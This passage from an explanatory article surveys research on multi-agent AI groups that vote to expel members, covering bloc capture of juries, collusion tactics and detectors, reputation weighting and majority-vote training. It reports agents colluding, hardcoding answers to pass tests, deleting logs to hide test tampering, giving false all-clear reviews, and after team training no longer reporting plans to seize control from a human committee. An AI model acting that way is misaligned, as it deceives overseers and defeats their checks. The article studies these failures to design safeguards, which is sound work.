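Once a dishonest coalition held around half of the system, it could win control of the peer juries and have honest members expelled. Independent juries and juries designated as "police" were harder to take over than ordinary peer juries.

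Software can check formal proofs, so jurors judging them have better evidence than most, though this doesn't help against jurors that intend to ignore it. Such evidence may help explain the perfect record without a large bloc, but 200 simulations over 37 conditions is only five or six per condition, too few to rule out rare failures.

Capture at around 50% is expected if juries are drawn at random and decide by majority vote. A bloc of that size would control half of the juries, and in three attempts against the same agent it would have a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. EconoTimes doesn't give the juries' size, their thresholds or how much better the independent and police juries did, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

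A separate jury is harder for the bloc to capture if the bloc has a smaller share of the jury pool than of the whole group. If an operator vets a pool of police agents well enough that the bloc holds 10% of it instead of 50%, the bloc's chance of getting at least six of the 11 jury seats falls from 50% to 0.03%.

A police jury also concentrates the risk, because the same agents sit on every case. If six of its 11 members belong to the bloc, the bloc wins every time, whereas newly drawn juries would give honest agents a chance in each case. If the group elects its police one seat at a time by majority vote, a bloc with slightly more than half of the votes can fill every seat.

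### Liars that only need a deadlock

A dishonest group can protect an accused member without winning the vote, because the accused agent stays if the jury can't decide. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how easily liars can prevent a decision.

Each honest agent in the game starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits from the group choosing one number over another.

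Even so, only 41.6% of 600 games without any liars succeeded. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games, and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents, so liars made up at most a third of the group. The liars couldn't send different messages to different agents, forge identities or block messages. Successful agreement still collapsed quickly. Most of the failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely settled on a bad number.

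The stopping rule helps explain this. With four liars, the group has 12 members and needs eight votes to stop. If the liars withhold their votes, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round.

The experiment used two small models from one family and a single strategy for the liars. Stronger models would probably find it easier to agree on a number. A removal vote is also simpler in that jurors have only two options. But honest jurors may have real reasons to disagree about the evidence, while the agents in this game had no such reasons.

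### The form of the ballot

The threshold isn't the only part of a voting rule that can go wrong. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for groups of three agents running on Llama 3 models. Under three of the rules, the agents discussed a question until enough of them agreed: more than 50%, more than 66%, or all of them. Under the other four, they discussed it for three rounds and then voted in one of these ways:

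- In simple voting, each agent picks one answer.
- In ranked voting, each agent puts the answers in order.
- In approval voting, each agent supports as many answers as it likes.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers.

Whether voting or consensus rules worked better depended on the task. With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting rules scored about 55% on long murder mysteries, while consensus rules scored 28%. On three tests of knowledge, consensus rules scored 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points higher than voting rules. Stricter consensus rules also did better on reading-comprehension questions that the text didn't answer.

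The study provides little evidence on how high to set a threshold. Scores on a general knowledge test were 53.2% for a majority, 54.6% for a supermajority and 54.2% for unanimity. These differences are within the variation between runs. In a group of three, two agents are enough for both "more than 50%" and "more than 66%", so the majority and supermajority rules may have been identical. The researchers also planted no dishonest agents.

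It reports that approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often voted for every answer. Jurors asked to mark every agent that deserves removal might similarly mark all of them, with worse results.

Under some voting rules, a minority bloc can also choose who is removed. Suppose nine agents each name one agent to remove, and the agent with the most votes leaves. The six honest agents suspect different colleagues, and no suspect gets more than two of their votes. The other three agents vote as a bloc against agent 9, who is removed with three of the nine votes.

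Cumulative voting doesn't solve this. The bloc can put all 75 of its points on agent 9. If the honest agents split their 150 points evenly among three suspects, each suspect gets only 50. A yes-or-no vote on one accused agent with a fixed threshold is safer, because the bloc's three votes out of nine aren't enough to remove anyone.

### Giving confident agents more weight

Some designs try to tolerate more bad agents by giving better voters more influence. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight agents by confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

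Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They asked each agent for a number between 0 and 1, and they used a probe, a small statistical model that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They tested both methods in groups of seven agents, six of which they called Byzantine, and compared that share with the classical limit of less than one third.

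| All seven agents connected | First answers that were right | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Mathematics, probe | 14% | 100% |
| Safety questions, stated confidence | 26% | 30% |
| Safety questions, probe | 14% | 100% |

In the probe, one of the seven agents was right at first, and the whole group ended up adopting its answer. An ordinary vote would have gone against that agent, and a group with a rule for removing dissenters might have expelled it.

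But the six "Byzantine" agents ran on a weaker model than the seventh and answered as well as they could, so the study doesn't show that a group can tolerate six liars out of seven. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of all first answers were right, although six of the seven agents counted as malicious. The test also had only ten questions per subject, which the researchers had picked because strong models get them right and weak ones tend not to.

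When agents rely on stated confidence, a single liar could mislead everyone. In the first version of the loan case, eight agents correctly calculate $9,833.33 and agent 9 invents $9,500. If the eight report a confidence of 0.95 and agent 9 claims 1.00, the eight all adopt agent 9's figure in the first step, and the vote is then unanimous.

An agent can't raise its score on the probe just by claiming to be certain. However, the operator needs access to the model's internal activity and a set of questions with known answers to train the probe. On held-out questions, the best probes were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and subject. Zheng and colleagues did not test the probes on agents that knew the right answer but had been told to give a wrong one.

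### Ignoring the least credible neighbours

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticises reliance on self-reported confidence for this reason, and proposes Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent judges the others for itself. In every round, an agent writes its own answer, exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs. It then ignores the F lowest-scoring neighbours and revises its answer using the rest.

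The method assumes that no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours. A bad neighbour may be an adversary, which can do anything, or a faulty agent, which follows the rules but gives unreliable answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* treats faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine, since a few rounds of revision may correct them.

The agents also need enough connections for good answers to spread. The network must be "(F + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. In a fully connected group of nine, the smaller of two such sets has at most four members, so each of them has at least five neighbours outside it, and the condition holds for F up to 4.

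In experiments on mathematical and common-sense questions, the method suppressed the influence of bad agents and improved results in various networks, while earlier methods got worse under attack.

This protection depends on the agents' ability to score one another's answers, which shared mistakes undermine. In the second version of the loan case, agent 1 wrongly counts every month as 30 days, so it would probably give its lowest scores to agents 7, 8 and 9. With F set to 2, it would ignore two of them and still read the third, but with F set to 3, it would ignore all three and see only answers that match its own. Raising F to guard against more dishonest agents therefore also makes it easier for a mistaken majority to shut out a correct minority.

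The damage is easier to undo than an exclusion, though. Agent 1 stops reading agent 9's answer for one round, but agent 9 remains in the group, keeps its vote and can still reach other agents. Agent 1 also scores everyone again in the next round, so it may read agent 9's answer again if the explanation is better.

### Detecting agents that work together

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the bloc itself. It describes three ways dishonest agents can work together in a discussion. In "false consensus", they endorse one another and challenge anyone who disagrees. In "targeted suppression", they keep attacking one agent's credibility, whether or not that agent is right. In "group exclusion", they reject everything that outsiders propose. A bloc could use any of these tactics to prepare for a formal vote to remove an agent.

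The researchers tested the attacks on groups of five agents, two of them attackers, that discussed a question for up to three rounds. The table shows how often the group chose a wrong answer, averaged over five sets of questions. For comparison, the first column shows the results when the two attackers didn't coordinate and used whichever of two methods worked better.

| Model | Attackers acting separately | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
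|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32% | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47% | 54% | 48% | 54% |

Two agents out of five can't win a majority vote on their own, yet they misled the group about half the time. The jury calculations above assume that honest jurors always vote correctly, so a bloc that can also persuade some of them is more dangerous than those figures indicate.

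The defence, GroupGuard, works in three steps. First, an auditor agent labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information, and looks for sets of agents that support one another while attacking others. One of its measures is the "loyalty" of a set C,

loyalty = (total strength of support between members of C) / (|C| × (|C| − 1)),

where |C| is the number of agents in the set. The second step gives the suspects multiple-choice questions designed to draw out malicious intentions. Finally, software permanently cuts off all messages from the agents that this test confirms as malicious, which amounts to exclusion without a peer vote.

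GroupGuard's average detection accuracy was between 71% and 88%, depending on the model and the attack. For false consensus on DeepSeek-V3.1, monitoring alone was 63% accurate, and adding the trap questions raised this to 83%. After the software cut off the attackers, the group's accuracy on its task recovered to 94%.

The trap questions are also the main protection for an honest minority, because the first step doesn't distinguish such a minority from a conspiracy. In the loan case, agents 7, 8 and 9 agree with one another and challenge the other six. If each fully supports the other two, their loyalty score is 6 / (3 × 2) = 1, the same as for perfect colluders.

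Accuracy of around 80% is also less reassuring when colluders are rare. Suppose five of 100 agents collude, and a detector misjudges 20% of agents of either kind. It catches four colluders but also flags 19 honest agents, so 19 of its 23 removals are wrongful. In the experiment, 40% of agents were attackers, which makes this problem much smaller. Tao and colleagues also warn that real attackers might learn to behave like honest agents to avoid detection.

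Another approach is to make agents less likely to collude. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that verify one another's work and are supposed to approve it only if it comes with the required evidence. Feedback that rewards approval without evidence teaches them to collude as they work. Fewer than 200 training interactions cut the rate of collusion in a 27-billion-parameter model from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how often the agents completed their tasks. The trained agents received the misleading feedback even more often, but no longer based their verdicts on it. This helps an operator who can train every voter, but not one whose group includes agents that someone else has built to vote together.

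## Tracking what repeated removals do to the group

The odds that a bloc captures a jury apply to a single vote. When a group votes repeatedly, each removal changes who votes next, so one mistake can make another more likely.

In a variation on the loan case, agents 1 to 5 count every month as 30 days and get $10,000, while agents 6 to 9 count actual days and get $9,833.33. All members vote on every removal, and a removal requires votes from two thirds of the current members.

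The mistaken camp can't remove anyone at first, because it has five votes and needs six. Now suppose that agent 6 sees the others' answers and gives in, as many models did in the conformity experiments. The camp of six accuses the remaining three agents one at a time:

| Vote | Members | Votes needed | Votes for removal | Share | Agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 67% | 7 |
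| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 86% | 9 |

The first removal only just passes, and if agent 6 changed its mind before the second vote, the removals would stop. By the third vote, its change of mind would make no difference, because the group has shrunk to seven and the original five can remove agent 9 on their own. Leaving the accuser and the accused off the jury, as in the earlier loan cases, produces the same three removals.

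### What unanimity hides

All six remaining agents now answer $10,000. Agreement has risen from 56% to 100%, but no agent has learned anything new about the contract. A vote is evidence for an answer only if its result is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. This group removed everyone who disagreed, so it would be unanimous in either case, and the vote doesn't change the odds that $10,000 is correct. If the six agents were instead independent and each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous vote would mean odds of 4^6, or 4,096 to 1, that they were correct.

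The removals also affect questions unrelated to counting days. Suppose the group next has to interpret a clause on when a payment is due if the date falls on a public holiday. Agents 1 to 4 misread the clause, and agents 5 to 9 read it correctly. The original nine would have voted five to four for the right answer. Without agents 7, 8 and 9, the vote is four to two for the wrong one.

Four out of six is also two thirds, so the four mistaken agents can now remove agent 5 and then agent 6, whose switch allowed the removals to begin.

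### When removals help

The same process improves a group if it removes agents that are usually wrong. Suppose seven of nine agents are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the other two are right 30% of the time, and all of them err independently. The majority is right 91% of the time. Removing the two weak agents raises this to 97%, but removing two of the good ones lowers it to 85%.

*DRF* (2025) describes dynamic reputation filtering, in which agents rate one another, and the system builds these ratings into reputations that it uses to filter out weak agents. In a small test of 30 programming tasks, it performed better and cost less on average than the other agent systems compared.

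Voters with no information about who is dishonest do much worse. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a party game in which a bloc hides in a larger group. In each round, the whole group votes out one player and learns whether that player belonged to the bloc. The bloc then secretly removes one honest player. Without other information, honest players can do no better than vote out someone at random.

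In a large group, the bloc then has a reasonable chance of winning once its size is around the square root of the group's, or roughly 100 members out of 10,000. Under these rules, two bloc members hidden among nine players win about 70% of the time. But if one honest player is a detective, who can learn one player's allegiance per round, the bloc needs a fixed share of the group to have a comparable chance.

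The square-root result doesn't carry over directly to peer voting, since few schemes let a bloc secretly remove an extra member each round. The detective's effect is more relevant. A single reliable source of information can be worth more than many additional votes.

### Losing voting weight instead of membership

Some systems never expel an agent but change its voting weight according to its record. A simple rule starts every agent at a weight of 1 and updates it after each vote:

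- new weight = old weight × 1.2 if the agent voted with the winning side
- new weight = old weight × 0.8 if it voted with the losing side

Suppose the nine agents price three loans in a row. Agents 1 to 5 make the 30-day mistake on every loan, but this time agent 6 doesn't give in. The last column shows what would happen if a tested calculator, rather than the vote, decided which agents gained weight.

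| | Weight of each mistaken agent | Weight of each correct agent | Mistaken agents' share of the total | Their share if a calculator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote 1 | 1 | 1 | 56% | 56% |
| Vote 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 65% | 45% |
| Vote 3 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 74% | 36% |
| After vote 3 | 1.73 | 0.51 | 81% | 27% |

By the third vote, the five mistaken agents hold more than two thirds of the weight, although no agent has changed its answer. They can now win a weighted vote to remove a member, which they couldn't do before. If one of them later joins the other four on a different question, five of the nine agents support the correct answer but hold only 35% of the weight. With the calculator, the correct agents win from the second vote on.

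Johnson's local reputation score would change the voting weights even faster if it alone set them. After one vote, winners would score 2/3 and losers 1/3, giving the five mistaken agents 71% of the total weight. The full protocol slows this shift by mixing in a second trust score, limiting each agent's weight and keeping newcomers at the minimum weight.

Johnson argues that honest agents will earn higher reputations over time, but admits that the argument is circular because it assumes they already hold most of the weight. The system can reinforce an honest majority but isn't guaranteed to create one. By the same reasoning, it can reinforce a mistaken majority. Reputation weighting improved results in Johnson's simulation, but the honest agents there voted according to each entry's true quality, so the simulation didn't test what happens when they share a mistake.

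Other systems also reward agreement, with various safeguards. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) scores agents in a negotiation on five kinds of behaviour. One score concerns outliers and draws on research into unfair ratings, though the paper cautions that a minority position may be justified.

In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how reputation can overrule a correct majority. Ten agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three dishonest agents with good reputations give (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if each dishonest agent has more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of an honest one.

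Their system therefore also assesses each answer to the current question by measuring its agreement with the others and having a small language model check its content. It limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. On mathematics problems with dishonest agents in the group, the system got 62% right, compared with 54% for the best alternative. The limit on copies would help in the original loan case, where the six mistaken agents share a model. It would do less against different models that make the same mistake, because the system updates reputations using its own quality estimates, not the correct answers.

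Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use a judge from outside the team instead. Their rule is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning, the contribution measures how much the agent influenced the team's answer, and the reward runs from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. If the judge recognises that an answer is wrong, the agents behind it lose credibility, while a dissenter that contributed nothing to it keeps its score.

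In teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, the credibility scores raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5, from 65% to 75.5% on school mathematics. But the scores depend on a judge's opinion rather than a verified outcome, and accuracy on that test fell by 54% when the researchers used a weaker judge. In some of the mathematics experiments, a plain majority vote did better than the scores.

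*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to using verified outcomes. It proposes basing an agent's reputation on both peer feedback and task records, such as whether the agent finished and how quickly. Agents caught giving dishonest feedback can lose a deposit or their place in future groups. Task records help catch agents that don't do their work, but they don't necessarily show whether the work was right.

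### Training on the majority's answer

Majority votes can also change the voters themselves. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, which makes it produce similar outputs more often. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote, in a method they call test-time reinforcement learning:

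1. The model answers the same question 64 times.
2. Software treats the most common answer as correct.
3. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answer more likely, and the process repeats.

The voters here are repeated attempts by one model, not separate agents. But the effect resembles exclusion, because minority answers become rarer and are less likely to win the next vote.

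The method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. The model's average across four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. On another mathematics test, the method did nearly as well as training on the correct answers.

At the start, the most common answer was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues explain that this happened because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. Suppose ten attempts include the correct answer once, one wrong answer twice and seven other wrong answers once each. The software rewards the two attempts that agree and gives the correct one nothing, so three rewards are wrong, but it rightly gives nothing to the other seven.

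A vote with only two options has no such protection. If the majority is wrong about whether to remove an agent, only votes for the wrong verdict earn a reward. Training agents to match the verdicts of past juries would therefore be riskier than the mathematics results suggest.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this kind of training leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority's answer. If training continued until it had made full use of one round of rewards, the new probability would be

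p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2 and the most common answer starts at 40%. It would then rise to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. In practice, each update goes only part of the way. The formula has the same form as the voting-weight rule, since each round multiplies the majority's odds by a constant. Whether the answer is correct doesn't enter into it.

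A model trained on majority votes ends up giving the most common answer every time if that answer stays the same. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this training at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but later the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable of the many settings the researchers tried failed after about 1,000 training steps. But training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, so the method can still be useful in a limited role.

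Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems as three models trained. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Most of the overall gain came from more reliable answers to problems the models could already solve. One small Llama model got worse on 54% of the problems in a test even though its overall score held steady or rose slightly.

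On the problems this model eventually lost, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the last third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the correct one rarely came back. This decline was much smaller in stronger models. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems, got worse on only 0.8%.

Taking more votes doesn't solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of a wrong majority. The first is chance, when a small sample happens to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give, and its effect shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The second is that the model usually gives the wrong answer, in which case a larger sample only makes the wrong result more certain. Their method trains more cautiously when the vote is split, which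 helps with the first cause, but they acknowledge that a decisive wrong majority can still look highly reliable.

### Limiting the damage

Lin and colleagues reduced the losses by protecting minority answers. While the most common answer was still changing from step to step, their method gave a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also trained less on problems where one answer had taken over after a period of competition. These two measures and a third cut the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28% on the small Llama model, without using any correct answers.

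A group that removes agents can preserve its minority in a similar way, most simply by suspending agents instead of expelling them. If the suspensions of agents 7, 8 and 9 had ended before the question about the public holiday, the group would have answered it correctly by five votes to four. Suspensions have to end automatically, because if readmitting an agent takes a two-thirds vote, the group can keep it out. The drawback is that an agent that really does invent figures also comes back.

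Johnson's protocol makes it easier for an agent to recover its reputation by letting old evidence fade. While an agent is inactive, its counts of good and bad outcomes shrink at the same rate. Suppose an agent has had one good outcome and seven bad ones. Both counts start at 1, so they are now 2 and 8, which gives a score of 0.20. After 100 inactive rounds at the rate used in the simulation, the score is still 0.20, but the next good outcome raises it to 0.37 instead of 0.27. The agent still has to get that good outcome, which is difficult if a good outcome means agreeing with a mistaken majority.

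The protocol also treats broken agents differently from dishonest ones. An agent that makes random errors goes into quarantine, where it has less voting weight but receives no further penalties while its operator repairs it. If the operator doesn't repair it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

A cap on removals gives someone time to notice a mistake. If the nine agents could remove only one member between audits, agents 8 and 9 would still be there for the holiday question. The vote would be four to four, and the operator could send the question to a person. But if several agents really are faulty, a cap makes the group keep most of them until the next audit.

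The group could also keep basing the threshold on its original size, so that removal always takes six votes. This wouldn't stop the camp of six from removing agents 7, 8 and 9, but it would prevent the four agents that misread the holiday clause from removing the other two.

Stricter conditions for removal can reduce attempts to remove a peer. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, telling agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut their votes for removal by 28 percentage points.

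Operators should also keep each removed agent's answer, its reasons and the original count. In the nine-agent example, that record would show that the group's unanimity began as a five-to-four split. Operators can also let removed agents keep answering questions without counting their votes. On the holiday question, their answers would show that five of the original nine agents disagreed with the group's decision.

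In Johnson's protocol, everyone who approved an entry loses a lot of reputation if the group later retracts it. If a later audit clears a removed agent, the agents that voted to remove it could lose reputation in the same way. But this correction has to come from someone the mistaken majority can't outvote.

Readmission may also require the group to acknowledge what happened. Chen scripted five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group mistreated it while the rest went along. Afterwards, the agent identified less with the group. Agents that had only watched did too, but their drop was about half as large. The rest of the group restored this identification by publicly reprimanding the two, although the agent still didn't forgive them.

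### Leaving to form another group

A minority that can leave doesn't have to wait for the majority to readmit it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies a form of this in a game where AI agents join groups to share costs. Each group has a leader, called its centre, that makes decisions for the members and can take money from them. Members can leave to join another group, start their own or act alone.

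The threat of leaving works less well in larger groups. If a group of m agents shares a fixed cost κ equally, losing one member raises the centre's own share by

κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ / (m(m − 1)).

With a cost of 1, the loss is 0.17 in a group of three but only 0.01 in a group of ten. For the values in the experiment, groups of three to seven were large enough to be worth joining and small enough for the threat of leaving to deter the centre, if nobody replaced the agent that left.

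The researchers ran ten 20-period simulations, each with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents. At least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods. But the groups kept growing, splitting and re-forming, and some reached 14 members. Exploited members always had to leave at the end of the period, yet exploitation remained common because centres could attract replacements, including agents that had left earlier.

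Members did somewhat better when agents started separately than when everyone started in one group. After the first period, centres exploited members 42% of the time instead of 53%, but they still kept 92% of the gains from cooperation. When everyone started in one group, members ended up slightly worse off overall than if they had stayed independent.

When the researchers put the larger GPT-6 Sol in charge of the same decisions, it started new exploitation in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna. In cases where only Sol did so, its explanations often mentioned that new members would replace those who left, while Luna's focused on the downside of losing them.

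The study tested whether agents exploit one another. It did not test whether separate groups find the truth, and none of its agents faced a vote on whether it was right. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the threat of leaving would restrain a mistaken majority. The six agents in the loan case lose little when agents 7, 8 and 9 leave, especially if the operator replaces them with three more copies of the same model.

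Leaving could be more useful as a way to preserve an answer. If the three departing agents form a second group and both groups report to the same operator, the operator receives two figures, $10,000 and $9,833.33, instead of one unanimous mistake, and has a reason to check the contract.

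## Checking that agents enforce the rules fairly, and at all

A group with the power to exclude members can also fail by not using it. In Google DeepMind's simulation of 100 agents, the group expelled every offender when no large bloc had formed. In other experiments, though, agents overlooked misconduct, kept quiet about it, voted against removals or were lenient toward an offender that paid them.

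A group removes an offender only if some agent looks at its work, reports what it finds and convinces a jury. If these steps succeed 50%, 80% and 90% of the time, the group removes

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%

of its offenders. An auditor who looked only at the votes would see juries convicting 90% of them.

### Work that nobody checks

Agents may miss an offence because each one leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the data supplied, so the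 agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than 5 points with two less capable Claude models.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act instead. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer dangerous failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across models, the single agent led by 24 points. That lead fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

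Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether the coders reviewed one another, had dedicated reviewers or answered to the manager. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points. Naming a lead without the specification had uneven results on two of the five models, all of which were Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

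A group that votes on exclusion could similarly have one agent investigate members and file complaints, and keep that agent off the juries. But one investigator may have too much to check. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to review its teammates' code and activity logs. One teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. The researchers counted a "false all-clear" when the reviewer didn't report the deletion and made a claim about all the logs after opening only some of them.

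Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear when they had one or four teammates to review. With eight teammates, the two models' combined rate rose to 21% of runs, and with sixteen it reached 74%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate with sixteen teammates was 6%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log. All these models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the problem was incomplete checking, not leniency. An operator can detect incomplete checking automatically by comparing the files a reviewer opened with the files it made claims about.

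### Seeing misconduct and not reporting it

Agents that do learn of an offence often don't report it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) set up 420 teams, each with three agents and a fourth that followed a script. Each agent had a coding task in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so code that followed the instructions couldn't pass them all. In 140 of the teams, the scripted agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer directly into its code.

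Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this cheating in more than 90% of its final reports to the user, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models mentioned it in 0% to 20%. Agents hardly ever confronted the cheater, and only two of the 420 agents in these teams urged it to tell its user. Announcing that a human auditor read the chat made no clear difference to the reporting rate, which was 31% with the announcement and 29% without.

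Leniency does not explain all of this silence, because no GPT-5.6 Sol agent read the confession. But the five models that rarely reported the cheater also cheated in 78% to 100% of runs in which the scripted agent said nothing. The two Claude models never cheated. A jury drawn from the five models would consist mostly of agents that had committed the same offence.

An offence that nobody challenges can also spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when a scripted agent was silent, 98% when that agent confessed to cheating, and 45% when it told the others that it had reported the faulty test honestly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated if the team's shared record already showed a cheat as accepted. That experiment covered only one model, but it suggests that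 a complaint is more effective before the group has accepted the work.

An agent may recognise a violation and still leave it in place. Wu and colleagues had leading models take over coding tasks from a weaker model that had cheated. In 44 of 165 runs, the new model failed and the cheat was still in the final code, often after the model had called it wrong.

Training agents as a team may make them less willing to report problems to outsiders. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in groups of up to nine agents that shared a single reward for the result. They tested it at ten points in training on scenarios where the agents could alert a human authority:

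| Scenario | Reporting early in training | Reporting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | 100% of runs | at most 7% of runs |
| Other agents plan a cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Engineers must sign a falsified safety report | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

In the third scenario, reporting fell below 40% and then recovered, and the net change over training could be due to chance. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part in the misconduct themselves. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this explanation. An operator who trains agents on group results should therefore test reporting separately from refusal.

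### Voting against removal

When a case does come to a vote, agents may be reluctant to remove anyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested this with five agents that fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, so the group needs 35. When fish are abundant, the lake can supply 50 units a round without running down. Under the worst scarcity, it can supply only 28, enough for four agents. The agents write laws as computer code, software previews the effects, and the agents decide by majority vote.

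Laws that would exile a named agent made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of laws limiting the catch. Under the worst scarcity, most exile laws would have removed at least two members at once. Agents voted for such laws 6% of the time when the law would have removed them, and only 18% of the time when it would have spared them.

An agent in this game can be exiled without breaking a rule, so a vote against exile isn't necessarily lenient. To find out what changes the vote, the researchers showed one fixed removal law to eight models in 5,760 separate ballots. They varied whom the law removed, how scarce the fish were and a short note added to the instructions.

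Without a note, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time under abundance and 34% under the worst scarcity. A note about their duty to the community raised the 34% to 91%, while a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the duty note raised agents' votes for their own removal by 36 percentage points and for a peer's by only 6. The self-interest note lowered votes for their own removal by 14 points and raised votes for a peer's by 13.

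Telling agents that the removed peer would die cut votes for removal by only 10 points, compared with 28 for the due-process requirement described earlier. The law on the ballot met none of the due-process conditions, so agents that voted against it were applying the requirement correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have voted to remove a peer if the conditions had been met. An operator needs to test that before relying on such a requirement.

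The form of the ballot made an even bigger difference. In another experiment, a removal law passed on 8% of ballots when the preview named an agent who would leave immediately, and on 15% when it showed only that one agent would leave. When the removal would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect, the law won 55% of votes. Two thirds of the voters in that version mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so most had noticed it. When resources were abundant, the delayed removal got 23 points less support than a matching law that raised the agent's catch limit instead. When they were scarcest, the two laws got equal support.

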